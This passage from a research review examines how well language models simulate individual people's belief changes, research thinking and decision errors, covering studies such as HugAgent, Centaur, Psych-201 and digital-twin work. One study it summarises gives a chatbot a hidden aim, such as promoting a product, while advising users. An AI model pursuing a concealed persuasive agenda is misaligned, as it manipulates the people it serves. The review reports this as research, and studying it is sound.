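The two findings may be compatible. A scenario in HugAgent changes something about the policy itself, which gives people a good reason to reconsider, while three comments from strangers don't change most people's minds. A model that always predicts a small change would predict too little in the first case and too much in the second. In both cases, it would fail to predict who changes their mind.

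The comment rankings are the clearest evidence that the models missed individual differences. The correlation between each person's ranking and their simulation's was close to zero for all six models, from −0.04 to 0.02. The participants disagreed about which comments were convincing, but each model tended to rank the same ones higher regardless of whom it was simulating. If Dr Matos and Paulo both read a comment about privacy and another about crime, such a model would probably rank the same comment higher in both roles.

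The models needed a participant's starting stance to predict the final one. When they had to infer the starting stance from the other information, they predicted too few strong opinions, and all six then mispredicted the final stances as well. Demographics and personality made no consistent difference in the three models on which Pohl and colleagues tested this. Those facts also barely predicted how participants changed, so they could have helped even an ideal model only a little. The participants' reasons for their starting stance might have been more useful, but the study didn't collect them.

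Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, found a stronger link between predicted and actual changes in belief in a study of 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. The participants asked a chatbot for everyday advice, for example on whether to start investing. In some conditions, the chatbot had a hidden aim, such as promoting a product. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Four models then read the conversation and the first rating and predicted the second. The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. Adding demographics and personality scores again made little difference to most models.

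This was an easier task, because the conversation included the person's own replies, and a reply like "that makes sense, I'll look into it" shows that they have been persuaded. Even so, most of the predictions were not very accurate. The participants' ratings changed by just under 16 points on average, so predicting no change for anyone would have given an average error of the same size. Without the personal profiles, the average error was 14.3 for GPT-4o and between 15.6 and 16.6 for the other three models.

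GPT-4o underestimated how far people would move towards higher ratings, by 1.3 points on average, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 overestimated it by 2.1 and 2.8 points. All three models received the same conversations, so part of the bias depends on the model.

### Giving a model a map of someone's beliefs

If models don't infer which reasons matter to a person, it might help to give them an explicit map of those reasons, as *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* proposed. HugAgent's chatbot draws such maps and uses them to choose its next question, but HugAgent reports no test of whether the maps improve predictions.

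Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested explicit maps of beliefs against real changes of mind in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. They represent a simulated person's beliefs as a Bayesian network, in which beliefs are linked and each has a probability. For example, the belief that short videos reduce people's attention span supports the belief that social media are making people stupid. When someone tries to persuade the simulated person, a language model splits the message into separate claims and identifies which beliefs or links each claim affects. A fixed rule then adjusts the probabilities, and the language model writes a reply that fits them.

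Adding the network made the simulation less easily swayed by repetition. Moore and colleagues compared GPT-5's arguments with a crude persuader that only repeated that the statement was true or false. Ordinary simulations, which had only a prompt, moved more in response to the repetition than to the arguments. In one case, repetition moved an ordinary simulation by 89 points out of 100, while GPT-5's arguments moved it by less than one. A language model acting as judge also rated how humanlike the conversations were, giving 81 out of 100 to the simulation with the network, 80 to real conversations and 65 to the ordinary simulation.

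The improvement almost disappeared when Moore and colleagues tested the simulations against real people. In a pilot with 76 participants and one statement, they compared each person's final beliefs, and the changes in them, with those of simulations that had started from similar beliefs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.143 with the network and updating rule, and 0.145 both for the ordinary simulation and for one with the network in the prompt but no updating rule. They describe the result as a pilot signal, not a decisive difference.

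Predicting a person's outcome from that of another participant with similar starting beliefs gave a slightly larger error, 0.151. One person's reaction is a noisy guide to another's, so this figure isn't a human limit the way a retest would be. But it suggests that similar starting beliefs leave much of the difference between people unexplained. In a related analysis of 84 conversations, 44 people barely changed their views, while the other 40 changed a lot early on and then drifted partway back.

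Moore and colleagues also built one network for each statement, not for each person, so everyone who discussed a statement had the same beliefs connected in the same way, with different starting probabilities. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) similarly starts with a generic person. In its prompts, a model is told that it is a resident in a wildfire evacuation and asked whether two of the resident's beliefs strengthen or weaken each other.

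Such a design can represent Dr Matos and Paulo starting with different degrees of concern about privacy, but not the possibility that privacy affects her view of cameras but not his. To test that possibility, researchers would have to draw a separate map for each person before the new evidence arrives, then compare its predictions with those made using someone else's map. This would take a lot of questioning. Even with a shared map, Moore and colleagues had to ask participants about every supporting belief before and after the conversation, and they did so for only one statement.

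## Applying a person's way of thinking to a new subject

In the HugAgent interviews, what people said about one policy barely helped GPT-4o predict their reactions to another. Either the model missed a habit of thought that people applied to both subjects, or they had no such habit. Psychologists debated whether people have such habits long before language models existed.

### Cognitive style and its critics

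A cognitive style is the way a person usually takes in information and approaches problems, not how well they do it. The American psychologist Herman Witkin studied it with a rod inside a tilted frame. Participants had the experimenter turn the rod until it looked upright. Witkin called people field-dependent if the frame misled them into leaving the rod tilted, and field-independent if they ignored the frame and came close to the true vertical. He believed that this difference also affected how people learn and solve problems.

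In 1976, the British psychologist Michael Kirton proposed a style specific to problem-solving. Adaptors improve the way things are already done, while innovators prefer to do them differently. If Dr Matos's waiting room is always full, an adaptor in her place would rearrange the appointments, and an innovator might replace half of them with phone calls. If her style is stable, she should show the same preference when her choir runs out of money.

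Cognitive style fell out of favour in mainstream psychology in the late 1970s, according to the Association for Psychological Science, though researchers in education and business kept using it. Many of their studies lacked a clear definition of style. Style is also hard to measure. In a later test from Witkin's group, people look for a simple shape hidden in a complicated drawing. Field-independent people should find it faster, but so should anyone with good spatial skills, so a high score may reflect ability more than style. Some style tests also classify the same person differently on a second attempt, even though style is supposed to be stable.

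*Cognitive styles in the context of modern psychology* (2007) reviewed the field's theoretical and experimental problems and proposed a common framework. A later report by Kozhevnikov, Evans and Kosslyn arranges styles in a grid of four levels of processing, from perception up to the monitoring of one's own thinking, and four families of style, such as rule-based or intuitive processing. The families are independent, so we can't infer how much Dr Matos relies on context from the fact that she follows rules. If that is right, no single label describes how she thinks, and a simulation would have to learn several habits separately.

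### Why copying should fail on a new subject

Suppose a scholar has spent ten years on machine translation and now moves to medical scans. The scholar always suspected mistakes in the translation training data and cleaned the data before changing the model. A simulation that copies might propose a translation technique for the scans or repeat the scholar's favourite terms. A simulation that has picked up the habit would propose checking whether the radiologists labelled the scans correctly. The habit is still useful when the subject changes, but most of the old phrases and methods no longer fit.

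The separation isn't perfect, because techniques spread between fields and scholars reuse their own. Many other researchers also question their data, so a test of transfer still needs a comparison with people in the same field.

### Published papers as a record of thought

*Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (March 2026) turns this idea into a benchmark. It covers 217 AI researchers and 3,422 of their papers. Ten senior doctoral students prepared the papers of 100 of these researchers by hand, and software prepared the rest. The main results are based on the hand-prepared papers.

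The designers relied on papers with the scholar as first author, who in AI has usually done most of the work. From each introduction, the annotators copied out four passages without rewording them:

- the background, which describes the field and the problem
- the motivation, which explains what is missing and why it matters
- the approach, which gives the main idea
- the solution, which explains how the scholar carried it out

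They then grouped each scholar's papers by topic, using the most recent topic as the test and the earlier ones as the personal data. The test papers were typically about two years newer. A model received the background of a test paper and had to write an approach and a solution. In one case, it had to propose a study given that good teachers fill gaps in a learner's knowledge and that nobody yet knew how well language models could teach other models.

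An introduction is a doubtful record of how someone thought. Authors write it after the work is done, leave out the dead ends, and present the final idea as the natural answer to the problem. Supervisors and co-authors also shape it.

One example printed in the study shows how serious the co-author problem can be. The test paper, *SemEval-2014 Task 9* (Rosenthal, Nakov and colleagues, 2019), describes a competition in detecting the sentiment of tweets. GPT-5.1 received two earlier papers as personal data, including *Solving Relational Similarity Problems Using the Web as a Corpus* (Nakov and Hearst, 2008). The scholar being simulated is evidently Preslav Nakov, but Sara Rosenthal is the test paper's first author, so the example appears to break the first-author rule. The competition also continued one from the year before, which had already largely set the approach. Even a perfect simulation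 of Nakov might therefore not have written this introduction.

### Five conditions and six scores

The designers varied what else the model saw besides the background:

- nothing
- two papers by another scholar, chosen at random
- two of the scholar's own papers on earlier topics
- two of the scholar's own papers on the latest topic, but not the test paper
- the test paper's real motivation and core idea, which comes close to giving the answer away

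GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, then scored each proposal from 1 to 5. The semantic score measures how similar the proposal is to what the scholar did. A 3 means the right problem with a different method, and a 4 means the same core idea. The prompt already contains the problem, so a 3 is not hard to get.

Five consistency scores measure how well the proposal fits the scholar's habits:

- Premise: how the scholar frames problems, for example by tracing them to noise in the data.
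- Strategy: what the scholar prefers when goals conflict, such as general theory over practical applications.
- Logic: how the scholar builds an argument, for instance by turning complex problems into symbols.
- Keywords: the scholar's vocabulary, such as "feature manifold" where others would write "embedding space".
- Taboos: whether the proposal avoids approaches the scholar has criticised.

The keyword score is really about expression, which other tests have shown to be the easiest thing to copy.

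The table shows the results for four models. In each cell, the first number is the semantic score and the second is the average of the five consistency scores.

| What the model saw | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 3 | Gemini 2.5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No papers | 3.22 / 3.09 | 3.41 / 3.52 | 3.48 / 3.81 | 3.64 / 4.18 |
| Another scholar's papers | 2.94 / 2.88 | 3.19 / 3.36 | 3.27 / 3.63 | 3.49 / 4.10 |
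| Own papers, earlier topics | 3.13 / 3.12 | 3.33 / 3.56 | 3.42 / 3.81 | 3.62 / 4.22 |
| Own papers, latest topic | 3.44 / 3.58 | 3.59 / 4.03 | 3.59 / 4.02 | 3.72 / 4.40 |
| Real motivation and core idea | 3.63 / 3.71 | 3.83 / 4.17 | 3.86 / 4.17 | 3.99 / 4.50 |

Models given a scholar's own earlier papers scored 0.13 to 0.19 points higher on the semantic score than models given another scholar's, and 0.07 to 0.28 points higher on the individual consistency scores. The designers conclude that models can reproduce behaviour specific to one person. Adding papers on the latest topic raised the consistency scores by another 0.33 on average. The designers take this further gain as evidence that the models failed to find what stays constant in a scholar's thinking when the topic changes.

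### Little gain over knowing nothing

The first row of the table weakens the first conclusion. All four models had slightly lower semantic scores with the scholar's own earlier papers than with no papers. Of the 19 models the study reports, 18 had lower semantic scores with the scholar's own papers and one had the same score. The scholar's own papers led to higher scores than another scholar's mainly because the other scholar's papers lowered the scores. A model that tries to use two papers on robot vision in a proposal about tweets will probably write a worse proposal, whoever wrote those papers.

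The other scholars' papers were also a random selection, so they were probably further from the test topic than the scholar's own. A fairer swap control would use a colleague's papers on the same earlier topics. Without that control, the gap of 0.13 to 0.19 could come from differences in subject matter alone.

Giving the models a scholar's own earlier papers raised the average consistency scores of the four models in the table by at most 0.05 points. The clearest gain was on taboos, where all 19 models scored better with the scholar's own papers than with no papers or another scholar's papers. This may be a small sign that the models picked up something about the individual. The gain could also arise because a proposal that stays close to a scholar's old methods is unlikely to include one the scholar dislikes.

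The gap between earlier and latest topics is also hard to interpret. Papers on the latest topic contain more relevant facts, so they would help even a reader who ignored how the scholar thinks. Some may even be follow-ups that restate the test paper's idea, because the designers describe leaving out only the test paper.

### What the judge may be rewarding

GPT-5.1 with no information about the scholar outscored Llama 3.1 with the real motivation and core idea on all five consistency scores. GPT-5.1 averaged 4.18, but a model that knows nothing about the person should not score much above 3, the score the judge gives a proposal that "could have been written by any researcher in the field".

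GPT-5.1 may have recognised some of the test papers. The sentiment competition took place in 2014, so a model released in late 2025 could easily have the paper in its training data, along with much of Nakov's other work. The scores probably also reflect general quality. Switching from Llama 3.1 to GPT-5.1 without any personal data raised the average consistency score by 1.09 points, while giving Llama the scholar's earlier papers raised its average by 0.04.

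Length may also raise the consistency scores, because a long, detailed proposal has more chances to touch on something in the scholar's record. The real approach and solution together average about 200 tokens, whereas GPT-5.1's printed proposal for the tweets runs to several pages, with equations, baselines and a plan for further experiments. Similarity and consistency scores can also rank models differently. Without personal data, DeepSeek-R1's proposals were much less similar to the real papers than Llama 3.1's (2.53 against 3.22), but they scored higher for consistency with the scholar (3.66 against 3.09).

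The judge's description of each scholar is also questionable. A language model wrote it after reading the test paper together with the scholar's earlier papers, describing how the scholar's current thinking was "inherited from" the older work. The model was told to rule out similarities common to the whole field, but it had no other scholars' papers for comparison. A model given these instructions will probably find some continuity in almost any set of papers. Giving it one scholar's test paper and another scholar's earlier papers would have been an easy way to check this.

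### Human judges and the line between method and thought

Three senior doctoral students also judged proposals from two models, with one paper from each of the 100 scholars in each condition. They sorted the proposals into four categories:

| | Unrelated to the scholar's thinking | Imitates earlier research | Attempts to think like the scholar but fails | Succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, earlier topics | 11% | 58% | 31% | 0% |
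| Qwen3-235B, latest topic | 3% | 35% | 60% | 1% |
| GPT-5.1, earlier topics | 9% | 51% | 38% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1, latest topic | 3% | 26% | 67% | 4% |

This is the strongest evidence in the study that transfer is rare, and the printed proposal for the teaching study is an example of failed transfer. The scholar's earlier papers were about sentences with words like "and" and "or", and about grading students' short answers. Qwen 3 proposed to build on the same collection of sentences, reuse the same training method, and combine the same two kinds of features as in the grading paper. In its sample lesson, a student answers that a car didn't start because it lacked fuel, and is then given that same explanation. In the real paper, the teacher model predicts which questions an explanation would help the student with most, and uses its limited number of explanations on those.

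The prompt partly encouraged such copying, however. It described the model as "a brilliant researcher" and offered the earlier papers as inspiration, but it didn't mention that one person had written them or include an instruction to think like that person. Two papers are also very little evidence of a lifelong habit. A human assistant with the same instructions would probably have borrowed methods too.

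GPT-5.1's proposal for the tweets is harder to classify. One of the earlier papers had treated the web as ready-made training data, on the grounds that people mostly use words correctly in edited text. GPT-5.1 proposed to treat hashtags such as "#fail" as ready-made labels for sentiment. This could be described narrowly as copying a method from an old paper, or more broadly as applying a habit of looking for existing labels to a new kind of text, and both descriptions fit. The real paper took a different approach and extended an annotated collection of tweets for a competition among 46 teams.

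Such cases may explain why the three judges agreed only moderately, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.43. The judges also had to decide whether a failed proposal had "attempted" to think like the scholar, which is close to guessing at a model's intentions. With only 100 proposals per condition, the difference between 2% and 4% could easily be due to chance, but the shift from imitation to failed attempts is too large to be.

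It is also unclear how high a score was possible, because the judges didn't rate the scholars' real solutions without knowing they were real, or guesses by people who had worked with the scholars. If only a fifth of the real solutions had counted as successful transfers of the scholar's own thinking, the 4% should be compared with 20% rather than 100%.

### Prompts based on psychology, and training on the scholars

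The designers then tried to improve two small models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, each with eight billion weights. The first method added a personality profile. GPT-5.1 estimated Big Five scores from two of the scholar's earlier introductions, with instructions not to mention the research field. Adding the profile raised the average consistency scores by about 0.12 points compared with using no personal data.

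The second method put the resulting draft through three more steps. The model wrote questions about the scholar's past work, revised the draft using passages found by retrieval software, and then rewrote everything in the role of the named scholar. This method worked better, especially for Qwen 3, whose average consistency rose from 3.52 to 3.97, while Llama's rose from 3.09 to 3.33.

The designers attribute the gains to the theories of cognition behind the prompts, and take Qwen 3's larger gain as a sign that the benefit depends on how capable the model is. A simpler explanation is that the last step used a profile with the same five headings as the scoring: premise, strategy, logic, keywords and taboos. The prompt told the model to replace general terms with the scholar's keywords and remove anything the scholar avoids, which directly targeted two of those headings. Qwen 3's semantic score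 also rose, from 3.41 to 3.64, so its proposals did come closer to the real papers. But no version of the test used another scholar's profile, so the results can't show how much of the gain depended on having the right one.

Training helped less. A separate adapter for each scholar raised the consistency averages by only 0.07 for Llama and 0.03 for Qwen. The small gains are not surprising, since the scholars averaged fewer than 19 papers each, including those reserved for the test. The designers also trained each model on all the scholars together, with a written profile showing whose work each example was. This lowered every consistency score (five for each model) except Llama's for taboos. Qwen's average fell from 3.52 to 2.87.

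The designers' explanation is that training on many people at once averages away what is distinctive about each. That is plausible, but their scores for wording suggest other possibilities. Joint training raised the word overlap with the real papers more than any other method, from 22% to 28% for Llama and from 23% to 27% for Qwen, yet the resulting proposals got some of the lowest marks for thinking like the scholars. The models may have learned to sound like an introduction without proposing anything sensible. Or they may have learned to be as brief as a real introduction, and the judge preferred something longer.

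### Designing a better test

Judging by the human ratings, models from 2025 that were given two of an author's old papers, but not told to imitate the author, rarely produced anything that experts recognised as that person's thinking applied to a new topic. It is still unclear whether they could do so with better instructions and more material, and the models of late 2026 are considerably stronger.

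A better test could cancel out general quality by giving two scholars' simulations the same new problem. Write s(A, B) for the score of a proposal based on scholar A's papers when the judge compares it with scholar B's habits. Then:

individuation = [s(A, A) + s(B, B) − s(A, B) − s(B, A)] / 2

Suppose the two proposals score 4.3 and 4.2 against the right scholar, but 4.2 and 4.1 against the wrong one. The individuation is (8.5 − 8.3)/2, or 0.1, so almost all of each score comes from qualities that would suit either scholar. If a stronger model raised all four scores by half a point, the individuation would still be 0.1. The two scholars should have worked on similar topics, for example as students in the same laboratory, so that subject matter can't reveal which scholar a proposal is meant to match.

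Researchers could also test models on work by a single author, which would remove doubt about whose thinking it records, and on papers published after the model's training ended, which the model could not recognize. Better still, they could record scholars thinking aloud as they work on an unfamiliar problem, which would capture the false starts that paper introductions leave out. Former students and co-authors could try to predict the same scholars' ideas, to show how much people who know a scholar well can get right.

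A useful first step would be to check whether these scholars' ways of thinking carry over between subjects at all. Experts could try to match a scholar's recent papers, with the names and technical terms removed, to the right set of earlier papers from among several. If they did no better than chance, that would support the critics of cognitive style, at least for these scholars, and a model's failure to carry their habits to a new topic would not count against it.

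## Predicting a person's choices and mistakes

Suppose a new study finds that a common antibiotic is dangerous when taken with a heart drug. Dr Matos hasn't read the study and prescribes the two together. A language model trained on text that includes the study could avoid this mistake, but it has to predict that Dr Matos will make it. To simulate someone who doesn't know a fact, a model must either lack that fact or at least answer without using it. Such mistakes are revealing because they depend on what this particular doctor never learned, forgot or overlooked.

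Cognitive scientists were predicting individual people's choices, including poor ones, long before language models existed. Their method needs no interviews or personality questionnaires.

### Describing a person with a few numbers

The method starts with a formula for how people choose. Researchers adjust a few numbers in the formula, called parameters, to best fit one person's choices.

One such parameter is loss aversion, the extra weight a person gives to losses compared with gains. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Dr Matos wins or loses some money. In a simple version of prospect theory, a leading account of decisions under risk, the value of this gamble to her is:

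value = 0.5 × gain − 0.5 × λ × loss

Here λ is her loss aversion. If it is 2, losing €10 feels as bad as winning €20 feels good. People don't choose with perfect consistency, so a second formula turns the value into a probability:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−0.2 × value</sup>)

The 0.2 sets how consistent her choices are, and researchers would normally estimate it too. Suppose she accepts a gamble to win €30 or lose €10 but refuses one to win €30 or lose €20. The table shows how probable these choices are for three values of λ.

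| Loss aversion (λ) | Accepts the first | Refuses the second | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 27% | 24% |
| 2 | 73% | 73% | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 95% | 48% |

Of the three, a loss aversion of 2 fits best. The second gamble would have earned her €5 on average, so refusing it was a mistake if all she wanted was money. With λ at 2, the formula predicts that she will usually make the same mistake with similar gambles.

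Another common parameter, the learning rate, describes how fast someone revises an expectation:

new value = old value + learning rate × (outcome − old value)

Suppose Dr Matos expects a slot machine to pay out half the time, and it pays nothing on her next try. With a learning rate of 0.5, her estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.25, but with a rate of 0.1 it falls only to 0.45. A fast learner may abandon a good machine after one unlucky try, while a slow learner may keep playing long after a machine has stopped paying.

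### How stable the numbers are

These parameters are useful for simulating a person only if they last. Mkrtchian, Valton and Roiser (2023), in *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters*, had 50 people play a gambling game and a slot-machine game twice, two weeks apart. They measured stability with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if everyone's value stays the same and close to 0 if differences between people don't last. The correlation was 0.60 for the rate of learning from rewards, 0.63 for the rate of learning from punishments and above 0.75 for loss aversion. Estimating the parameters from both sessions together raised the correlations for the two learning rates to 0.71 and 0.85.

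A person's parameters from the first session predicted that person's choices in the second session better than other participants' parameters did. The parameters therefore captured something individual, though only within the same game.

Over a longer period, some parameters drift. Schurr, Reznik and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition*, gave 90 people seven tasks a week for 12 weeks and estimated 19 parameters, whose stability ranged from 0.49 to 0.99. When they simulated people whose parameters never changed, the same method gave almost perfect stability, so the lower figures reflected real changes in the participants. Some parameters changed with practice and others with mood.

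Other studies report less stability. *Reliability of gamified reinforcement learning in densely sampled longitudinal assessments* found stability of 0.53 for learning from losses but only 0.23 for learning from wins. In *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research*, participants' sensitivity to rewards and punishments almost tripled between their first session and another three days later. A simulation of Dr Matos based on a single afternoon of games might therefore copy how she behaves as a beginner.

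### Centaur

Each of these formulas covers one kind of task. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to cover many with one language model, Centaur. They collected data from 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 participants made more than ten million choices, and wrote out each participant's session as text. They then fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on this dataset, Psych-101. Training scored the model only on how well it predicted the participants' responses, not the instructions or task descriptions.

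Centaur estimates the probability of each possible next choice from a prompt containing the instructions and everything the participant has seen and chosen so far. The prompt doesn't have to include the participant's name, age or opinions. Suppose two people have just lost on the same slot machine. If one has always stayed after a loss and the other has always switched, Centaur can make different predictions for them. It uses the earlier trials to adapt its predictions to each person, whereas a traditional model uses a fitted learning rate.

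The score is the negative log-likelihood, −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what the person did. Lower is better. For participants outside the training data, Centaur averaged 0.44, which is equivalent to giving each actual choice a probability of about 64%. Llama without the fine-tuning averaged 0.58 (about 56%), and traditional cognitive models averaged 0.56 (about 57%). Centaur also predicted choices well when the researchers changed the story around a task from spaceships to magic carpets, or added a third option to a game with two.

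However, the comparison with cognitive models was uneven. Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters for each cognitive model to all the training participants and used it for everyone in the test. A cognitive model could follow the rewards each person received, but it had to assume that everyone learned at the same speed, while Centaur could adapt to the individual.

In a separate analysis, the researchers did fit the cognitive models to each person. Participants chose between two products, each rated by four experts. A simple formula that combined the number of good ratings with the reliability of the experts scored 71.7, against 72.5 for Centaur, on a measure where lower is better. The researchers had used Centaur's predictions to improve the formula, so the result shows that Centaur can be useful for research. But it also suggests that Centaur's advantage may shrink when competing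 models are fitted to each person.

### Does Centaur think like a person?

Predicting someone's next choice is easier than reproducing a whole series of their choices. Suppose a participant picks one slot machine 53 times and then, when it stops paying, switches to a second machine for 47 more choices. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right 98 times out of 99. But if the model generated the choices itself, it would never leave the first machine.

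Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found a milder form of this problem in Centaur. They had it play a game in which the better of two machines becomes the worse one halfway through. In some runs, Centaur never switched machines. The original Llama predicted individual choices less accurately but adapted to the change more convincingly. On a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, Centaur was more likely than people to keep following old rules and to lose track of correct ones.

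Binz and colleagues had run similar simulations with better results. In a game about when to explore unfamiliar options, Centaur earned about as much as people did (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues tested the same game and found that the number of turns left did not affect Centaur's choices the way it affected people's. Together, these findings suggest that a simulation can match people's overall results without matching how they make their choices.

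Centaur may also rely too much on patterns in past choices. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took the four tasks on which Centaur predicted people best and either removed the instructions or replaced them with an instruction to always press J. Centaur still predicted choices better than the cognitive models on all four. On two, it did so even when given only the participant's earlier key presses. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* also attributes much of Centaur's advantage to sequences of past choices.

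The test with misleading instructions is weaker evidence against Centaur than it looks. The real participants were never told to press J, and their recorded choices made that obvious, so a good predictor should have ignored the instruction. Centaur also did better with the original instructions, so it made some use of them. The result from key presses alone is a more serious problem. A tendency to repeat or alternate is part of how an individual behaves, but someone who knew only that about Dr Matos would know very little about how she decides.

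Other critics object that Centaur lacks human limits. O'Grady (2025) reports in *Science* that they found it could recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman reaction times. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that even a model without these faults would not explain behaviour just because it predicted it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that Centaur's makers infer human-like processes from outputs that match people's.

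Centaur's defenders can reply that a simulator may be useful even if it doesn't work like a human mind. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents experimented on participants simulated by Centaur, and some of the resulting theories also held for real people. That supports using Centaur to study people in general. But the simulated participants in each experiment saw the same choices in the same order, so the study doesn't test whether Centaur can stand in for a particular person.

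### Assistant training and human error

Most digital twins use assistant models rather than models trained on human choices. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions to test how assistant training affects predictions of behaviour. They used the same score as for Centaur and a new data set, Psych-201, which extends the earlier collection to 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses.

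In one of the tasks, participants press one key if a word exists in English and another if it doesn't. In the printed example, the person rejects "seaplane", which is a real word. To score well, a model has to give enough probability to mistakes like this one. A model that gives this response a probability of 40% receives a penalty of 0.92, while one that gives it 5% receives 3.0.

Post-training made the models worse at predicting a person's responses in almost every comparison. The average drop was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models, and it was largest in tasks about language and reasoning. Overconfidence could be part of the reason, but the post-trained models also picked the person's actual response less often, which overconfidence alone wouldn't cause.

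The gap grew across generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, though these differences are still small. The base models also improved with each generation, so the gap may have widened because the assistants improved less than their base models, rather than because they became worse at predicting people.

Further training can also improve predictions. Centaur, a post-trained model, predicted responses in new Psych-201 tasks 0.28 standard deviations better than the model it was built on. Training seems to do harm when it teaches models to give good answers, because a simulation needs the answers people actually give.

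### Why descriptions of participants did not help

Binz and colleagues also tested whether models predicted people's behaviour better when given background information about them. They began each session's transcript with short questions and answers about the participant's age, gender, nationality and education and, where available, diagnoses and questionnaire scores. The effect ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations and was negligible even in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

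*Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) is more optimistic, suggesting that recent versions of Centaur can simulate, for example, a 30-year-old with strong obsessive-compulsive traits doing a planning task. The Psych-201 results are a reason to doubt that adding such a profile to a prompt is enough to simulate that kind of person, at least until someone compares the simulations with people who fit that profile.

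But the null result supports only a narrow conclusion. The descriptions had little detail, and the prompt still included the transcript, which recorded how the participant had behaved in earlier trials. If a nine-year-old keeps choosing a machine that has stopped paying, a model can predict from the transcript that the child will choose it again, even without the child's age.

In that case, a description would help mainly at the start of a session. Psych-201 has about 125 responses per participant on average. Suppose a description improves predictions by 0.2 standard deviations for the first five responses and has no effect after that. The average gain over 125 responses would be 0.008 standard deviations, well within the range that Binz and colleagues found.

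They don't report results for first responses alone, which would be the simplest test of this explanation. Another test would replace a participant's earlier trials with someone else's from the same experiment. If predictions became much worse, the models must have been using the individual's own record, and the descriptions were redundant. For now, the result shows that a few facts about a person add almost nothing to a record of what that person has just done. It is much weaker evidence about the value of a two-hour interview, or about predicting someone's first decision in a new situation.

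### Choices with real money

Park and colleagues interviewed their participants for two hours and had them play five economic games for real money. In the dictator game, for example, one player decides how much of a sum to share with another. A player who cares only about money gives nothing, but many people give something. The table shows the average error over the five games, on a scale from 0 to 1.

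| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.39 |
| Interview and survey answers | 0.29 |
| Interview | 0.28 |
| Average choice for everyone | 0.28 |
| Demographics | 0.27 |
| Smaller model, fine-tuned, with interview and survey answers | 0.24 |
| Participants themselves, two weeks later | 0.21 |

The interviews and surveys, which had made predictions of opinions much more accurate, didn't help predict choices. No prompted simulation was clearly better than predicting the average. The correlation between simulated and real choices was 0.45 to 0.50 with the interviews and surveys, lower than the 0.56 with demographics. The participants' real choices had a correlation of 0.90 with their own choices two weeks later, so the participants were consistent enough to be predictable.

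The fine-tuned model gave nearly everyone the same answer, even though it looks better. Such a model can still beat a prediction of the average choice, because the median, not the mean, gives the smallest average absolute error. Suppose six out of ten people give away 50% of their money and four give nothing. Predicting the mean, 30%, for everyone is off by 24 percentage points on average. Predicting 50% for everyone is off by only 20, but neither prediction distinguishes the people who give from those who don't.

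The prompted simulations also favored the most profitable choice too strongly. Park and colleagues measured this tendency at 0.042 for simulations given demographics and 0.043 for those given the interview and survey answers, compared with 0.013 for people. After fine-tuning, the simulated players made the opposite error and contributed too much.

### Twins that know too much

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* found the same tendency, which researchers call hyper-rationality, in its 19 studies. The twins answered questions with correct answers, such as those about fees and surcharges, almost perfectly, unlike the people they represented. They also did better than those people on questions that required a feel for numbers. Each twin's prompt included the person's answers to 85 questions on cognitive ability, so the model had plenty of evidence of that person's mistakes.

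The twins also failed to reproduce two well-known quirks of choice that the people in the study showed. In the attraction effect, an option becomes more popular when a clearly worse version of it is added. For example, someone torn between a cheap camera and a good one may choose the good one after seeing a third that costs the same as the good one but takes worse pictures. In the compromise effect, an option becomes more popular when the other options make it the middle choice.

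Even when a twin makes a humanlike mistake, it may only be repeating what people did in a famous study. That would explain why the twins showed the default effect in a classic experiment from 2003 but not in a new one.

These results are mostly about averages. Twins make too few mistakes overall, but they could still rank people correctly by how much they know. Correlations between twins and people were higher than usual for questions about cognitive skills. If Dr Matos answers eight questions out of ten correctly and Paulo answers four, twins that score ten and nine put them in the right order, but would still give the wrong answer to someone who wanted to know whether Paulo would spot a hidden fee.

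### Three explanations

Assistant training probably explains part of the hyper-rationality. Developers reward assistants for correct and helpful answers, and the comparison of base and post-trained models shows that this makes models worse at predicting human responses, although the effects were small. Peng and colleagues also built twins on Centaur, a model trained on human choices, and these did worse than the ones built on GPT-4.1. The reason may be Centaur's older base model or an unfamiliar prompt format, but using a model trained on human choices evidently doesn't solve the problem by itself.

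Excess knowledge, the obvious explanation for the quiz results, can account for at most part of the problem. Peng and colleagues compare it to the curse of knowledge, people's difficulty in imagining not knowing something they know. But newer base models presumably know more than older ones, and they predict people better. A model can know that "seaplane" is a word and still give a sensible probability that a particular person will reject it. To do this, it has to keep its own answer separate from its estimate of the person's answer.

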